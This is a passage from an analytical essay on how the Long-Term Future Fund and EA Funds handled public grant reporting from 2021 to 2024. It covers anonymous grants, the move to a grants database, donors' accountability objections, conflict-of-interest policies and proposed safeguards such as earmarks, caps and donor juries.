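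The reader replied by proposing that EA Funds publish the types of grant it made privately while concealing the recipients. He, for example, was very sceptical that paying for individuals' mental health support was the best way to improve the long-term future, and he would be less likely to donate to a fund that made such grants. Other donors might feel the opposite. If EA Funds announced that it had spent $100,000 on mental health support in the last quarter, both kinds of donor would learn what they needed without learning who the recipients were.

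Bergal liked the idea and said she would discuss it with others. However, she wanted grantees to have as much privacy as they chose, including the right to stay out of even very broad categories. She guessed that most would agree to be counted in one. She thought the anonymous entries the fund had already published were still more detailed than people would like.

Both of her examples support the reader's proposal more than they support complete silence. An employer searching for a candidate's name would find nothing in a quarterly total, and neither would a colleague curious about somebody's health. The proposal protects privacy less well when a category contains few grants. If a fund makes only one private grant for mental health support in a quarter, the category total is that person's grant, and an acquaintance who knows when the money arrived may recognise it. A fund could reduce this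 risk by reporting once a year or merging small categories, though donors would then learn less about each kind of spending.

Another reader argued that a funder as flexible as EA Funds would benefit from the scrutiny that public reports allow. The December exchange ended with Bergal promising to think about the proposal, and objections to the policy continued for years.

### Illustration: when optional reports pay for themselves

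Bergal judged that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Gleave had described a similar trade-off a year earlier, while discussing whether the fund should favour grants that it could easily explain. He expected donors to give less when they could see less, so a fund had to choose between raising more money and doing more good with each dollar.

Suppose a fund receives donations D and achieves an average value v with each dollar, for a total of D × v. Optional reports bring in better applicants and raise the value per dollar by a fraction g. They also put off some donors, which costs the fund a share d of its donations. The new total is D(1 − d) × v(1 + g), so the fund gains when

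(1 + g)(1 − d) > 1.

Suppose a fund has $2 million a year, about what Bergal thought in December 2020 that the LTFF could use over the following year. Suppose also that the policy increases the good the fund does per dollar by 5% (g), as it would if the fund moved a tenth of its money from average projects to projects 50% more valuable. If the policy reduces donations by 4% (d), the remaining $1.92 million does as much good as $2.016 million did before, a slight gain. If donations fall by 5% instead, the remaining $1.9 million does as much good as $1.995 million did before, a slight loss. The break-even loss of donations is g/(1 + g), or about 4.8% here.

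EA Funds measured neither quantity. To estimate g, it would have had to identify the grantees who applied only because they could opt out, and compare their projects with the ones they displaced. To estimate d, it would have needed to know which donors left or gave less because of the policy. With effects this small, the policy could have done either net good or net harm.

The formula also leaves out some important factors. A fund with less money will normally drop its weakest projects first, so losing 4% of donations reduces its value by less than 4%. Some of the donors who leave will support similar work through another fund. But Gleave thought that accountability generally makes organisations work better. If managers choose less carefully when fewer people are watching, g will be smaller than an estimate based only on the new applicants, and could be negative.

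The LTFF was also coming to depend less on the donors the policy was most likely to annoy. According to its December 2021 report, it received $2,583,000 at the end of that year from Open Philanthropy and $1,417,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder of work on long-term risks. Bergal guessed that smaller donors would no longer give enough to cover the fund's grants and that it would rely mainly on large funders. If small donors supply a fifth of a fund's income and withdraw a fifth of what they give, d is only 4%. The remaining small donors still know less about where their money goes, but the test counts this only if they stop giving.

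### Early take-up

The December 2021 report covers grants that the fund paid in the second half of that year, which totaled $2,081,577 and went to 34 grantees. Two grantees, about 6%, asked for no public report. The fund said it had left out their grants but didn't disclose the amounts or purposes, so donors couldn't tell whether these were small stipends or two of the largest grants of the round.

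The report lists at least six other grants with an amount and a purpose but no real name. One of these grantees used a pseudonym. Including the two missing grantees, nearly a quarter of the 34 avoided being named. Most of these accepted an entry much like the one the reader had proposed.

The report also mentions two referrals to private funders, totaling $110,000. These seem unrelated to privacy. Two entries, for $50,000 and $60,000, name their recipients and note that a private funder was to pay. In both cases, the managers were concerned about whether the work would count as charitable.

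None of the six anonymous entries names an outside reviewer or mentions a unanimous vote, the safeguards reported in 2020. The largest grant was $90,000 for six months of AI alignment research, more than twice the size of the first anonymous grant. The fund explained it in one sentence, which described the recipient as someone with a strong track record. Writeups of named grants were also getting shorter, because the fund was making more grants and its managers had limited time, but donors can look up a named recipient's work if the entry is too brief.

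These counts only roughly indicate demand for the new option. EA Funds introduced it midway through the period, so some of the grantees must have applied under the old rules. They could still opt out later, since the managers consulted grantees before publishing the report in August 2022. The report also doesn't show whether any of the eight would have stayed away if public reports had remained compulsory. If all of them would have applied anyway, the policy left donors with less information without bringing the fund any new grantees from this group.

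## 2022 to 2023: A grants database in place of regular reports

The Long-Term Future Fund published its report on the second half of 2021 on 18 August 2022. By then, a six-month stipend paid in December had run out. In April 2019, by contrast, readers had seen the managers' reasons before CEA paid any grantees. Two months after the late report, EA Funds launched a public grants database and stopped publishing regular reports.

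### Nearly eight times as many grants

Asya Bergal became chair in February 2021 and replaced the fund's three yearly rounds with rolling applications. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (Bergal, 2023), written as she prepared to step down, she guessed that this had let the fund make good grants that other funders would have missed. The change also brought far more work. In 2020, the fund received 211 applications and made 34 grants worth about $1.3 million. From March 2022 to March 2023, it received 878 applications and made 263 grants worth about $9.1 million. Applications roughly quadrupled, but the number of grants to explain grew almost eightfold because the fund also accepted a larger share of applicants.

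The managers had other jobs and generally gave the fund three to ten hours a week. EA Funds as a whole had one full-time employee, Caleb Parikh. The LTFF had nine permanent and guest managers in August 2023, who at five hours a week each would work about 2,300 hours a year. That is less than three hours for each of the 878 applications. Habryka had estimated in 2019 that vetting a stranger properly took an extra five to ten hours. At two hours per writeup, explaining all 263 grants would take more than a fifth of the managers' time.

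Rolling applications also meant that managers no longer finished a batch of decisions together, which had been a natural time to write a report. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and the field lost a major source of money. More people applied to the LTFF, each decision mattered more, and the aftermath overwhelmed at least one manager.

By 2023 a single manager evaluated most applications, and Bergal provided a second check. She thought the fund had gone from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine". Fewer colleagues checked each decision than in 2019, and outsiders could check hardly any decisions. A former manager commented under Bergal's post that busy managers relied heavily on their own networks and on other people's impressions of applicants. The former manager had not returned to the fund, partly out of scepticism about moving money mostly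 within existing social circles "with relatively little supervision".

### From late reports to a database

The reports were already running late before the fund stopped requiring them. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues admitted in *July 2021* that their account of 18 grantees was "substantially delayed" and hoped to publish the next report very soon. The next was the August 2022 report, in which Bergal still planned to explain most grants in a sentence and to write more about large or particularly interesting ones. The EA Infrastructure Fund, a sister fund, also had delays. Daniel, Hutchinson and colleagues mentioned in *September-December 2021* a new process that would shorten the wait between decisions and public reports.

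Parikh announced the database on 18 October 2022, in *EA Funds has a Public Grants Database* (calebp, 2022). Each entry gave the fund, the grantee, the amount and a summary of the project. He called the old reports excellent, but they had taken up a lot of the managers' time and come out too slowly. He preferred managers to spend their limited hours evaluating applications. He hoped new entries would appear soon after each payment. He also suggested that managers might pick out a few grants each month and explain why they were excited about them. He thought the database and these highlights would keep most of the value of the reports.

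For applicants, he was probably right. People often asked him what EA Funds supported, and they could find the answer more easily in a searchable list of projects and amounts than in a dozen long reports. Monthly highlights would have helped donors less, because managers explaining their favourite grants have little reason to mention doubts.

### Bergal's reasons for stopping the reports

Several people told Bergal they were disappointed by the lack of detailed reports. She explained that she had stopped requiring them because the fund was overwhelmed with applications, and had hoped that individual managers would still choose to publish their reasoning. They mostly didn't, although one manager, Linchuan Zhang, wrote a post about what he had learned as a grantmaker. In hindsight, it seemed obvious to her that managers wouldn't publish their reasoning without her active encouragement.

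She saw a trade-off between contributing to "the epistemic commons", the knowledge and reasoning that a community shares, and making more good grants. She had always believed more in the second, at least for this fund, so she thought that ending mandatory reports and letting grantees opt out had both been good trades. She accepted that others could reasonably disagree and thought it a pity that the fund had not published more.

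Bergal didn't estimate how many extra grants the saved hours had made possible or how much they had improved decisions. The time saved was not enough to keep the fund punctual, and she wrote that the fund had become significantly less reliable over the previous year. Her argument is strongest for the smallest grants. Few donors would want a manager to spend an evening justifying $1,600 for a conference trip, but $316,000 for a training programme warrants more explanation. Her August 2022 plan to write more about the larger grants would have saved most of the time and still explained much of the spending, but it failed because nobody was required to carry it out.

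Open Philanthropy supplied about 45% of the LTFF's money in 2022, but by July 2023 the fund was trying to become more independent. It had $992,870 in reserve, about a month's spending, and wanted to raise at least $10 million for the coming year. Bergal guessed that payout reports would become somewhat more frequent as the fund did more of its own fundraising.

### Open Philanthropy's change in 2016

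Open Philanthropy had already cut back on grant writeups. It generally published an in-depth writeup of most grants until September 2016, according to its post *Why We Don't Write in Detail About Every Grant*. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky then explained why it was stopping in *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* (Karnofsky, 2016).

Open Philanthropy's reasons for making grants had become too complicated to explain publicly without an unreasonable amount of work. Karnofsky had spent more than 70 hours on two blog posts about why the risks of advanced AI were an outstanding opportunity for philanthropy, and they still gave only a broad outline. Most useful criticism came from specialists, since general readers never saw the full case and seldom had any to offer. Open Philanthropy had also moved into contested areas, where a detailed writeup could help opponents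 anticipate a grantee's plans or could expose staff to harassment. Programme officers had once used the same document to recommend a grant internally and to explain it publicly. Now that other staff wrote the public version separately, it took more work and no longer helped anyone decide whether to make the grant.

Parikh's reasons in 2022 were only about time and delay, but Karnofsky's argument also depends on a distinction between two kinds of organization. He thought near-complete explanation suited GiveWell, which exists mainly to make recommendations to the public, but not Open Philanthropy, which aimed to give as well as it could and share what it learned. The LTFF doesn't fit neatly into either group. Its grants were speculative and hard to explain, like many of Open Philanthropy's, but it was also asking the public for money, and those donors had to decide whether to trust its managers.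 Open Philanthropy's precedent therefore supports the LTFF's claim that writeups take a lot of time better than it supports doing without them.

Karnofsky also said Open Philanthropy would keep publishing more than a list of grants, promising annual reviews, explanations of its strategy in each area, and detailed writeups of grants that especially reflected its thinking. Staff other than the grantmakers could do much of this work. Open Philanthropy's *Our Process for Publishing Grant Pages* describes a communications team that drafted a short page about a grant for the grant's investigator to approve, though the team sometimes had a backlog.

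Open Philanthropy has since changed its name to Coefficient Giving, and it stopped making these short pages in mid-2025. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, each of its funds now has a database with "the vast majority" of its grants. Entries typically appear within a few months, though staff sometimes wait for the grantee to announce a grant first or combine similar grants. In rare cases they leave a grant out because publishing it could endanger the grantee or make the work much less effective.

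### The catch-up report of August 2023

On 2 August 2023 the LTFF published a single report on the sixteen months from January 2022 to April 2023 (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The fund had recommended $13.0 million in grants and paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants. The report included proper writeups of 15 grants, which came to about $1.6 million, or 12% of the money recommended. It listed the other public grants in a table, with one line for each. Four years earlier, the managers had written at least a few sentences about every grant.

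Another 52 grantees had asked for their grants not to be reported publicly. They received $1.41 million in total, which was about 11% of the money and an average of about $27,000 each. The share of grantees making this request had risen from 6% in the second half of 2021 to roughly 16%.

The 11% figure understates how much money went to recipients whom donors couldn't identify. Another 69 grants in the table, totaling about $2.06 million, list the recipient as "Anonymous". The largest is $250,000 for a conference. Together, the anonymous and unreported grants make up more than a third of all grants and roughly 27% of the money. None of the 69 has a writeup or mentions an outside reviewer, whereas the first anonymous grant, in 2020, had both.

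The report did explain things that a list of grants cannot show. The fund had raised its standard at the end of 2022, when money became scarcer, and Bergal and colleagues estimated that 28% of the grants made earlier that year would have failed the new one. They had also put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that met it. From this, a donor could estimate what another dollar would probably fund, and an applicant could see that the previous year's successful applications were a poor guide to their own chances.

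### What one line leaves out

The table lists a $220,000 grant to Alexander Turner in April 2023 for a "Year-long research stipend for shard theory and RL mech int research". The stipend was for studying how AI systems form values when trained with rewards, and how their internal workings produce their behaviour.

This grant was one of the 15 with a writeup. Habryka wrote it, having backed Turner in 2019 despite doubting his line of research. He still disagreed "pretty strongly" with the direction Turner had chosen, but he now thought the grants to Turner were probably among the fund's best in recent years. Habryka had often thought Turner's approach would be fruitless, but Turner had found more with it than he expected. Habryka wanted to reward work that showed he had been at least partly wrong.

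He also explained the size of the stipend. He usually started from an industry salary minus 30%, and he thought self-employed people should generally get 20 to 40% more to cover costs such as health insurance and payroll taxes. After FTX's collapse, he was no longer sure the fund should pay this much.

A donor who reads only the database entry can see that $220,000 is a lot for one person's year. The writeup adds a rule that the donor can dispute, and it shows readers who remember the 2019 report how the manager's view changed as results came in. The fund had made three other grants to Turner between 2020 and 2022 but published no writeups for them, so readers could not follow that change as it happened.

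According to the writeup, the fund had not yet paid the $220,000, but the table omits this. The EA Funds database likewise lists grants "recommended", so an entry doesn't prove that anyone received the money.

Two other grants appear in both the table and the writeups with different amounts. The table lists $72,000 for a retreat for the winners of an AI safety research contest, while the writeup gives $54,543. The table also lists $138,000 to "lobby the CFTC", the US regulator of futures markets, and legalise prediction markets. The writeup describes this grant as a $71,000 stipend for consultation and recommendations on regulation. The report doesn't explain either difference. Readers could notice the differences only because the fund had described these grants twice, which it did for very few grants.

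### What outsiders did with the data

People had wanted a combined list of grants for some time. In March 2022, a Forum user asked in *Is there an EA grants database?* (sawyer, 2022) whether anyone had put the main funders' grants in one place, because the separate lists were hard to search.

Weinberg and Chen (2023) launched *OpenBook*, a site listing about 4,000 grants from EA Funds, Open Philanthropy, FTX's charitable fund and others. Donors could see what an organisation had already received and from whom, and applicants could see who funded work like theirs. Most of the data came from an older site by Vipul Naik and Issa Rice. Readers soon found the Centre for Effective Altruism listed under two spellings and many grants filed under the wrong cause. Weinberg fixed the errors they reported but didn't want to spend more than about three hours a month on updates. EA Funds and Open Philanthropy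 offered machine-readable files, but some other funders' grants had to be copied by hand. In August 2023, a commenter on the LTFF's report described OpenBook as not very up to date.

Missing entries were a bigger problem than misspelled ones. In December 2023 a newcomer to the movement analysed the EA Funds database for *EA Funds a simple analysis of grants* and found that recorded grants had fallen sharply across all four funds that year. He suspected a delay in the data, partly because the funds' total balance had hardly changed since January while donations kept arriving. EA Funds asked him to postpone publication so that it could update the database. The Global Health and Development Fund's recorded total for 2023 then rose from zero to $3.4 million, and its total for 2022 from $4.8 million to $11 million. At least for that fund, grants had not been entered as promptly as Parikh had hoped.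 One reader asked why the 2022 figure had taken a year to correct, and why there had been no warning on the website that it was incomplete.

The database also let outsiders investigate individual grants. EA Funds published few reports on outcomes, so Nicolae (2024), in *Review of Past Grants*, used the database to find out what some projects had produced. One was a video game about a problem in AI safety, funded by a $100,000 grant from the LTFF. A fund manager replied that most early-stage ventures produce little, and that the sum would pay a competent software engineer for only two to five months at market rates. The database entry included what the project had promised, but not how likely the managers thought it was to succeed when they made the grant.

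Jacco Rubens tried to measure the whole movement's spending in *Historical EA funding data* (2025). He combined the databases of EA Funds, GiveWell, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, adjusted for inflation, and removed duplicate grants. Because 2025 was unfinished, he estimated the date up to which each funder's data was complete and scaled the total up to a full year. For example, GiveWell's data seemed complete to the end of June, so he doubled its total for the first half. He concluded that funding had declined steadily since 2022.

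The method works only if the entries are complete up to the chosen date. A funder that has entered half of its grants appears to have cut its spending by half. Commenters pointed out that GiveWell expected to grant $350 million in 2025, about $155 million more than Rubens had estimated, and that Open Philanthropy's database might be missing as much as half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. Rubens had also left out some large funders. After adding the new figures, he withdrew some of his observations and wrote that the fuller data contradicted an overall decline. But he could not correct the earlier years in the same way, so his new totals for 2024 and 2025 were much less comparable with his totals for those years.

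Later projects have made updating easier. *EA Grants Database* (Foerster 2026) introduced a site that a script can refresh in seconds from the funders' own data. Readers reported that the site's smallest grants looked like parsing errors, and that it showed no grants from Coefficient Giving after September 2025. Foerster fixed each problem the day they reported it.

Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, runs a newer site called Trace. In August 2026, Trace drew on more than 20 sources, including tax filings and recipients' own disclosures, and listed when each was last updated. *Announcing Trace* invites readers to correct anything missing or wrong. AI assigns most of the cause labels, which Manifund warns may be inaccurate. For funders that don't report their grants at all, Manifund uses its own best guesses of their total spending.

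## 2022 to 2024: Donors' objections and the safeguards they proposed

Readers argued about optional reports for more than two years in the comments on the announcement by abergal and Jonas_. The dispute sharpened after the exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. A US jury later convicted its founder of defrauding customers. One reader asked whether EA Funds had reconsidered how far the public should trust organisations that don't share where their money goes.

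### What donors could not check

Critics complained mainly that they couldn't verify what had happened to the money. One asked why anyone would donate to "some mystery fund". Another said they would accept the managers' judgement if they could see their decisions, because donors could then object to any they disliked. This critic wrote that, as things stood, the managers could be giving money to charities run by their friends, and warned that if EA Funds mismanaged its money, the scandal would damage the whole movement.

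A third critic said that EA Funds didn't have to publish its full reasoning, but did have to account properly for money it held on trust. The critic called "Don't you trust me?" a conman's question, but later explained that they did not think anyone was a con artist. They suspected that the sums were small and that the managers were sincere and mostly right, with an occasional human error. If so, little harm was done, but they had no way to confirm any of this.

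The policy covered all four EA Funds, so it also worried donors who had no interest in AI safety. One reader joined the discussion after seeing that the Animal Welfare Fund had made a large grant without disclosing it. A donor to the Global Health and Development Fund was 85% sure that GiveWell already published all of that fund's grants in a spreadsheet, but the notice about optional reports still bothered them, and they were thinking of giving to GiveWell directly. For that fund, the policy could drive away donors while helping hardly any applicants.

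### Which replies answered the accounting worry

EA Funds' new interim project lead replied that it referred private grants to private funders, so that donors would know their money wasn't paying for projects they could see little or nothing of. This doesn't fit the LTFF's figures. The August 2023 report counted 52 unreported grants but only two referrals to other funders. Another reply on behalf of EA Funds acknowledged that it had a small number of unreported grants of its own.

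That reply also said that the charity's trustees had oversight of large grants. Trustees are legally responsible for the charity and can ask who received any payment, so their oversight helps with the accounting worry. But EA Funds did not say what counted as large. The 52 unreported grants averaged about $27,000, and many may have been too small for the trustees to look at. Donors also didn't learn which grants the trustees had examined or whether the trustees had ever refused one.

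Linchuan Zhang, one of the LTFF's managers, wrote that he assumed, but had not verified, that the host charity and the fund's large backers had access to good auditors. He also argued that a list of grantees could never prove that nobody had siphoned off money. Outsiders would need a list of donors too, because a dishonest charity could hide income as easily as spending. He is right, and this is a good reason to rely on auditors. However, an audit would do little to address the suspicion that managers favoured their friends, because a grant to a friend can have all the right paperwork.

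One critic noted that the host charity's accounts named organisations that had received larger grants. An LTFF report had led another commenter to expect a grant to a Cambridge department in those accounts, but they couldn't find it. They also thought that almost all secret grants probably went to individuals, whom the accounts did not name.

EA Funds said that the vast majority of projects did not opt out. That was true of the LTFF, although anonymous and unreported grants together made up roughly 27% of the money in its August 2023 report. A low opt-out rate limits how much money could have been misused, but it doesn't show whether the managers spent the hidden part well. A manager could still help a friend quietly if the friend asked for privacy.

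Other replies mostly asked donors to trust the managers or give elsewhere. Zhang suggested that people who weren't comfortable trusting the managers could fund good projects in their own networks, support established organisations, or give to the new Longtermism Fund. The project lead said much the same, and admitted that because EA Funds tried hard to serve grantees, it might not serve donors as well as it could. This position is fair to donors who know about it before they give.

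Zhang also wrote that EA Funds was already much more public than the vast majority of institutions. That is probably true, given how little the law requires charities to disclose about individuals. But being more open than average may not have been enough, because LTFF donors needed more information than most charities' donors do. They were paying for a changing set of strangers' projects, whereas donors to a food bank already know what kind of work their money supports.

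The accusations had hurt Zhang, and he found he couldn't disprove them without sophisticated audits and information he had no access to. He didn't think a part-time manager should have to trace every dollar whenever someone online asked. He suggested that anyone seriously concerned could plan an investigation of fraud risk across the movement's charities, starting by talking to very good auditors, but nobody in the thread took this up.

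### A recommendation to "most people"

Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, had taken over handling donations to EA Funds. On its website, it advised "most people" to donate through a reputable fund focused on effectiveness, and listed eight funds, the first four of which were the EA Funds. Meanwhile, the project lead was telling critics that EA Funds was mostly for donors who were happy to rely on its managers' judgement.

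A commenter pointed out that these two descriptions didn't match, because most people are in no position to judge the managers. Each fund's page had a section on why a donor might choose not to give to it. The EA Infrastructure Fund's page mentioned concerns about the independence of its grantmakers, but no page warned that a fund might not account publicly for some of its grants, which the commenter thought many donors would consider highly relevant. Another participant agreed that there seemed to be a mismatch, but thought outsiders could understand the animal welfare and global health funds more easily than the LTFF. In 2024 another commenter linked to an archived copy of the website from that April and complained that the website still marketed the funds in the same way.

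Someone who knows nothing about AI safety can sensibly rely on a recommender who does, but the recommender then has to check what the donor cannot. For unreported grants, this means seeing the names and reasons in confidence. Otherwise the donor is trusting Giving What We Can, which is trusting the fund managers without having looked at those grants. A short warning on the donation page would have taken almost no effort and would not have identified any grantee. The project lead did say that EA Funds and Giving What We Can were exploring products designed more for donors.

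### Conflicts of interest and unnamed grantees

The suspicion about friends was hard to dismiss because managers and applicants often knew each other. In 2019 the LTFF handled conflicts of interest informally. A manager with a possible conflict, or a colleague who suspected one, described it next to the application in a shared spreadsheet, and the other managers decided whether that manager should vote. Up to then they had always agreed with the manager's own assessment. If a manager lived with the applicant, the fund usually also sought an outside opinion. Any manager could veto a grant. The writeup described the conflict if the conflicted manager's vote had mattered.

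Habryka proposed more formal rules in February 2020, in *Request for Feedback*. Under his draft, a manager would not vote on grants to close relatives or to current romantic partners or those from the past year. A manager could still vote on a grant to a housemate or close friend, but the fund would publicly disclose the relationship if it made the grant. As a rough guide, the draft counted people as close friends if they spent about four hours a month together, one to one or in small groups. It also required disclosure of shared projects with at least $10,000 at stake or more than 50 hours of work, but not of ordinary friendships.

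According to the draft, the LTFF expected to make many grants to people its managers already knew, so it would rarely require managers to withdraw from decisions and would compensate partly by being very open. Several readers thought this too lax. Habryka replied that often only one or two managers knew enough about a project to judge it, and that the whole committee could not spend more than about an hour on each grant. If the best-informed manager withdrew, the others would have to turn down a good project or vote mostly on their trust in the manager who had withdrawn.

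One reader objected to Habryka citing Open Philanthropy, which no longer published most of its conflicts of interest. Open Philanthropy answered to a few wealthy individuals who could presumably see private details, whereas the LTFF's donors depended on public disclosure to evaluate it. The reader compared this to the difference between private and publicly traded companies. Habryka said he wanted to copy only Open Philanthropy's reluctance to make people withdraw from decisions, and that the LTFF should remain very open about its conflicts. Other readers objected that publishing old relationships would invade people's privacy and might stop them from applying.

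EA Funds later took nearly the opposite approach. Jonas Vollmer shared a working version of its internal policy, under which a manager with a conflict of interest would by default neither discuss the grant nor vote on it. The manager would tell the fund's chair that a conflict existed, without having to say what kind, and would give up access to the evaluation document. They could still supply information, as a referee would. If the fund could not assess the application without this manager, it would consider sending the application to another good grantmaker. If that failed, it preferred an evaluation involving the conflicted manager to none, provided the chair and the head of EA Funds had discussed the case carefully. The policy didn't require public reports to mention conflicts or withdrawals.

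These rules probably gave better protection inside the fund than Habryka's draft, but they gave donors less to check. Anonymity removes most of what donors could still check, because outsiders can't look for a connection to someone they can't identify. The fund can't describe the relationship in much detail either, because "lives with one of our managers" might identify the person.

Open Philanthropy has a partial remedy that doesn't require publishing anything. Its grant investigators must keep a list of relationships and financial interests that might affect their work, and update it at least once a year. The list includes relatives, romantic partners, close friends, former employers and mentors. Because the list exists before an application arrives, a colleague can check for a conflict without waiting for the investigator to mention it. At a small fund, a trustee could check the names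 of anonymous grantees against such lists.

Conflicts could also involve the host charity. According to EA Funds' *Will the EA Infrastructure Fund make grants to Effective Ventures Foundation*, the Infrastructure Fund had supported several projects within the charity that ran it, including CEA. The page describes the fund's management team as independent of the charity. It says that managers closely associated with a recipient must not advocate for the grant. A critic on the Forum wanted EA Funds to promise at least that it would make no secret grants within its host charity. That promise would have been easy to make, because the recipients were established organisations with little need for anonymity and the conflict was obvious.

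### What earmarking would change

One critic asked why donors couldn't restrict their money to publicly reported grants. EA Funds replied that other donors' money would probably cancel out the restriction, because it made few unreported grants and a small proportion of its donors provided most of its funding. It said it would ask Giving What We Can to add the option if more people wanted it. When the question came up again under the LTFF's August 2023 report, a manager offered to create such an option if enough donors cared, despite the extra administrative cost.

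Suppose a fund receives $10 million and wants to spend $1 million on anonymous grants. If donors bar it from using 80% of the money this way, $2 million remains unrestricted. The fund can spend $1 million of that on anonymous grants and the other $1 million, along with the $8 million of restricted money, on public grants. Half of the unrestricted money now goes to anonymous grants, but the fund makes the same grants it would have made without the restriction.

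| Share of donations barred from anonymous grants | Unrestricted money | Spent on anonymous grants | Anonymous share of unrestricted money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $10 million | $1 million | 10% |
| 50% | $5 million | $1 million | 20% |
| 80% | $2 million | $1 million | 50% |
| 90% | $1 million | $1 million | 100% |
| 95% | $0.5 million | $0.5 million | 100% |

If a fund wants to spend a share a of its money on anonymous grants and donors bar a share e from being used for them, anonymous grants take up a/(1 − e) of the unrestricted money. The fund has to change its overall split only if e is greater than 1 − a, which here is 90%.

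A commenter made this point in 2023, arguing that most potential donors would understand that a restriction has no practical effect unless almost everyone uses it. The manager expected effects much sooner. If 80% of donations were restricted, the remaining donors would see half of their money going to anonymous grants, which would not be "an enticing offer". Both are right, because the commenter was describing what the fund could do with a fixed set of donations and the manager was describing how donors might react. If a quarter of the unrestricted donors disliked the 50% share and added a restriction too, only $1.5 million would remain unrestricted. The anonymous share of that money would rise to two-thirds, which might persuade more donors to do the same. The restriction could eventually limit the fund's anonymous grants in this way, even though it had no effect at first.

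A large donor's unrestricted money could allow a fund to keep making anonymous grants even if other donors refused to pay for them. Open Philanthropy provided about 45% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022. If it had set no restrictions and every other donor had barred the use of their money for anonymous grants, the fund could still have spent 10% of its total on such grants, using about 22% of Open Philanthropy's contribution.

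The result also depends on which grants the restriction covers. The 10% in the example is close to the 11% of money that went to grantees who asked for no public report. If donors also barred grants with a published purpose but no named recipient, the share would be about 27%, and the restriction would start to limit these grants once it applied to more than 73% of the fund's money. With 80% of the money restricted, a $10 million fund could spend at most $2 million on unnamed recipients instead of $2.7 million.

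Another critic replied to EA Funds that more donations mean more money for grants of every kind, including private ones. They compared this to buying meat, which on average leads to more animals being killed even if no single purchase does. This is a reason for donors who object to private grants to give elsewhere, but it doesn't show that a restricted gift would be better than an unrestricted one, since both free up other money.

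The manager suspected that people objected to private grants mainly because they didn't want to feel like "a sucker", rather than because of the grants' consequences. This impression came from discussions in which the people objecting also hadn't seemed very likely to donate. An earmark could satisfy donors who only want to know where their own gift went. It would also have given EA Funds a rough count of how many donors minded private grants, which it otherwise had to guess from a few angry comments. EA Funds doesn't appear to have introduced the earmark.

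### Safeguards short of naming everyone

In another Forum discussion, a commenter accepted that some grants needed privacy but wanted published limits on it. Like the reader who had asked for totals by category in 2021, this person thought EA Funds could usually tell donors what a private grant was for without identifying the grantee. The LTFF already published such descriptions when grantees agreed, but did not make this a rule.

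The same commenter wanted stricter conflict-of-interest rules for undisclosed recipients than for named ones. Of all the proposals, this one most directly addresses the fear that managers were funding their friends, and it doesn't require the fund to publish anything. A fund could say, for example, that no manager may vote on an anonymous grant to a housemate or close friend, and that someone outside the fund must review any such grant. Habryka's objection would still apply, since the excluded manager might be the only one who understood the work. In those cases the fund could pass the application to another funder or ask the applicant to accept a public entry.

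The commenter also proposed that for grants above a threshold size, managers should have to record a finding either that the fund could disclose enough for donors to hold it accountable, or that the grant was good enough to justify the loss of transparency. Judging by the LTFF's figures, a threshold could work well. One reader who sorted its anonymous entries by size found that most were for $30,000 or less, but that the larger ones made up much more of the money. A $30,000 threshold would have spared most anonymous grantees extra scrutiny and still covered most of the spending. Managers might keep grants just below the threshold to avoid the paperwork, so the fund would have to add together repeated grants to the same person.

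Other readers also thought the case for disclosure became stronger as grants grew. One was comfortable with robust pseudonyms for junior researchers and small grants, but wanted more disclosure for someone paid at a rate of around $200,000 a year. Even then, this reader didn't think the entry had to be searchable on Google. Keeping it out of search results could protect a grantee from a casual search by an employer while still letting donors see the record.

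The bluntest proposal was the commenter's pair of caps, one on what any minimally disclosed grantee could receive and another on the percentage of the fund's money that could go to such grantees. The LTFF's unreported grants alone would have slightly exceeded a 10% cap. A cap gives donors a guarantee they can understand without seeing any names, but the fund may reach it before the year ends and have to refuse an excellent applicant. It might also exclude research whose details could help someone cause harm. A manager thought it very important that at least one fund be able to support such research privately, but added that this work made up only a small minority of anonymous applications and shouldn't serve as an excuse for the rest.

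Most applicants who wanted privacy had more ordinary reasons. One manager suspected that some people, especially early in their careers, didn't want a small grant to associate them with effective altruism. Another replied that almost all the grantees were closely involved with that community, and that most who asked for privacy didn't want the association widely known. The second manager felt more conflicted about helping them conceal it. An applicant's health problem is nobody else's business, but a policy researcher's funding might matter to their readers.

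The manager who offered the earmark also suggested showing private writeups to larger donors. Grantees could agree to let the fund share their writeup with anyone who had given more than a certain amount around the time of the grant. The fund would raise money separately for grants that had to remain completely private. This would tell some donors why a grant was made as well as who received it, which is more than a public database does, but small donors would learn nothing new. Grantees might also not want large donors to see their writeups, because in a field as small as AI safety, a large donor may be their next funder or employer.

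The most elaborate idea was a jury of donors. The fund would select donors more or less at random and have them sign confidentiality agreements. The jurors would read roughly what the fund would otherwise have published, then vote on whether each grant was reasonable and whether the fund had good grounds for limiting disclosure, not on whether they would have made the grant themselves. The fund would commit in advance to publishing the vote totals. A grantee could strike a few people from the draft list of jurors, to keep the information from anyone they knew.

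The commenter wanted the jury to start with larger grants and often to review them without knowing the grantee's name. A critic replied that a jury that didn't know the name might approve money for somebody with a known history of bad conduct that the managers hadn't heard of or didn't care about. The critic also wanted jurors to examine small grants to individuals. The commenter conceded that there was a trade-off and suggested reviewing a random sample of the small grants.

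If 5 of the 52 unreported grants had been improper, a jury that examined 10 chosen at random would have had about a two in three chance of seeing at least one of them, and managers wouldn't have known in advance which grants it would read. The calculation assumes that jurors would recognise an improper grant, which is doubtful if they don't know who the grantee is or who the managers' friends are. It would make sense to let the jurors, or one trusted person working for them, check the names for conflicts of interest. The critic considered the jury a significant step in the right direction but thought they might still oppose secret grants overall as long as people continued to recommend the funds as a default.

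The LTFF does not seem to have adopted the jury, the caps, the size threshold, the special conflict rules or the reports to larger donors. The existing policy gives established organisations less favourable terms, which is similar to the higher standard the commenter wanted, but the terms depend on the type of applicant instead of the amount. Several of the proposals would have taken time that the overworked managers didn't have, though a published cap or a rule against anonymous grants to close friends would have taken very little.

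### Whether disclosure brings in more donations

If openness attracts donors, a fund can recover some of what it spends on reporting. Most of the research on this concerns ratings and badges for ordinary charities. GuideStar, a US charity database now part of the non-profit Candid, has awarded Seals of Transparency since 2013 to charities that add information to their public profiles.

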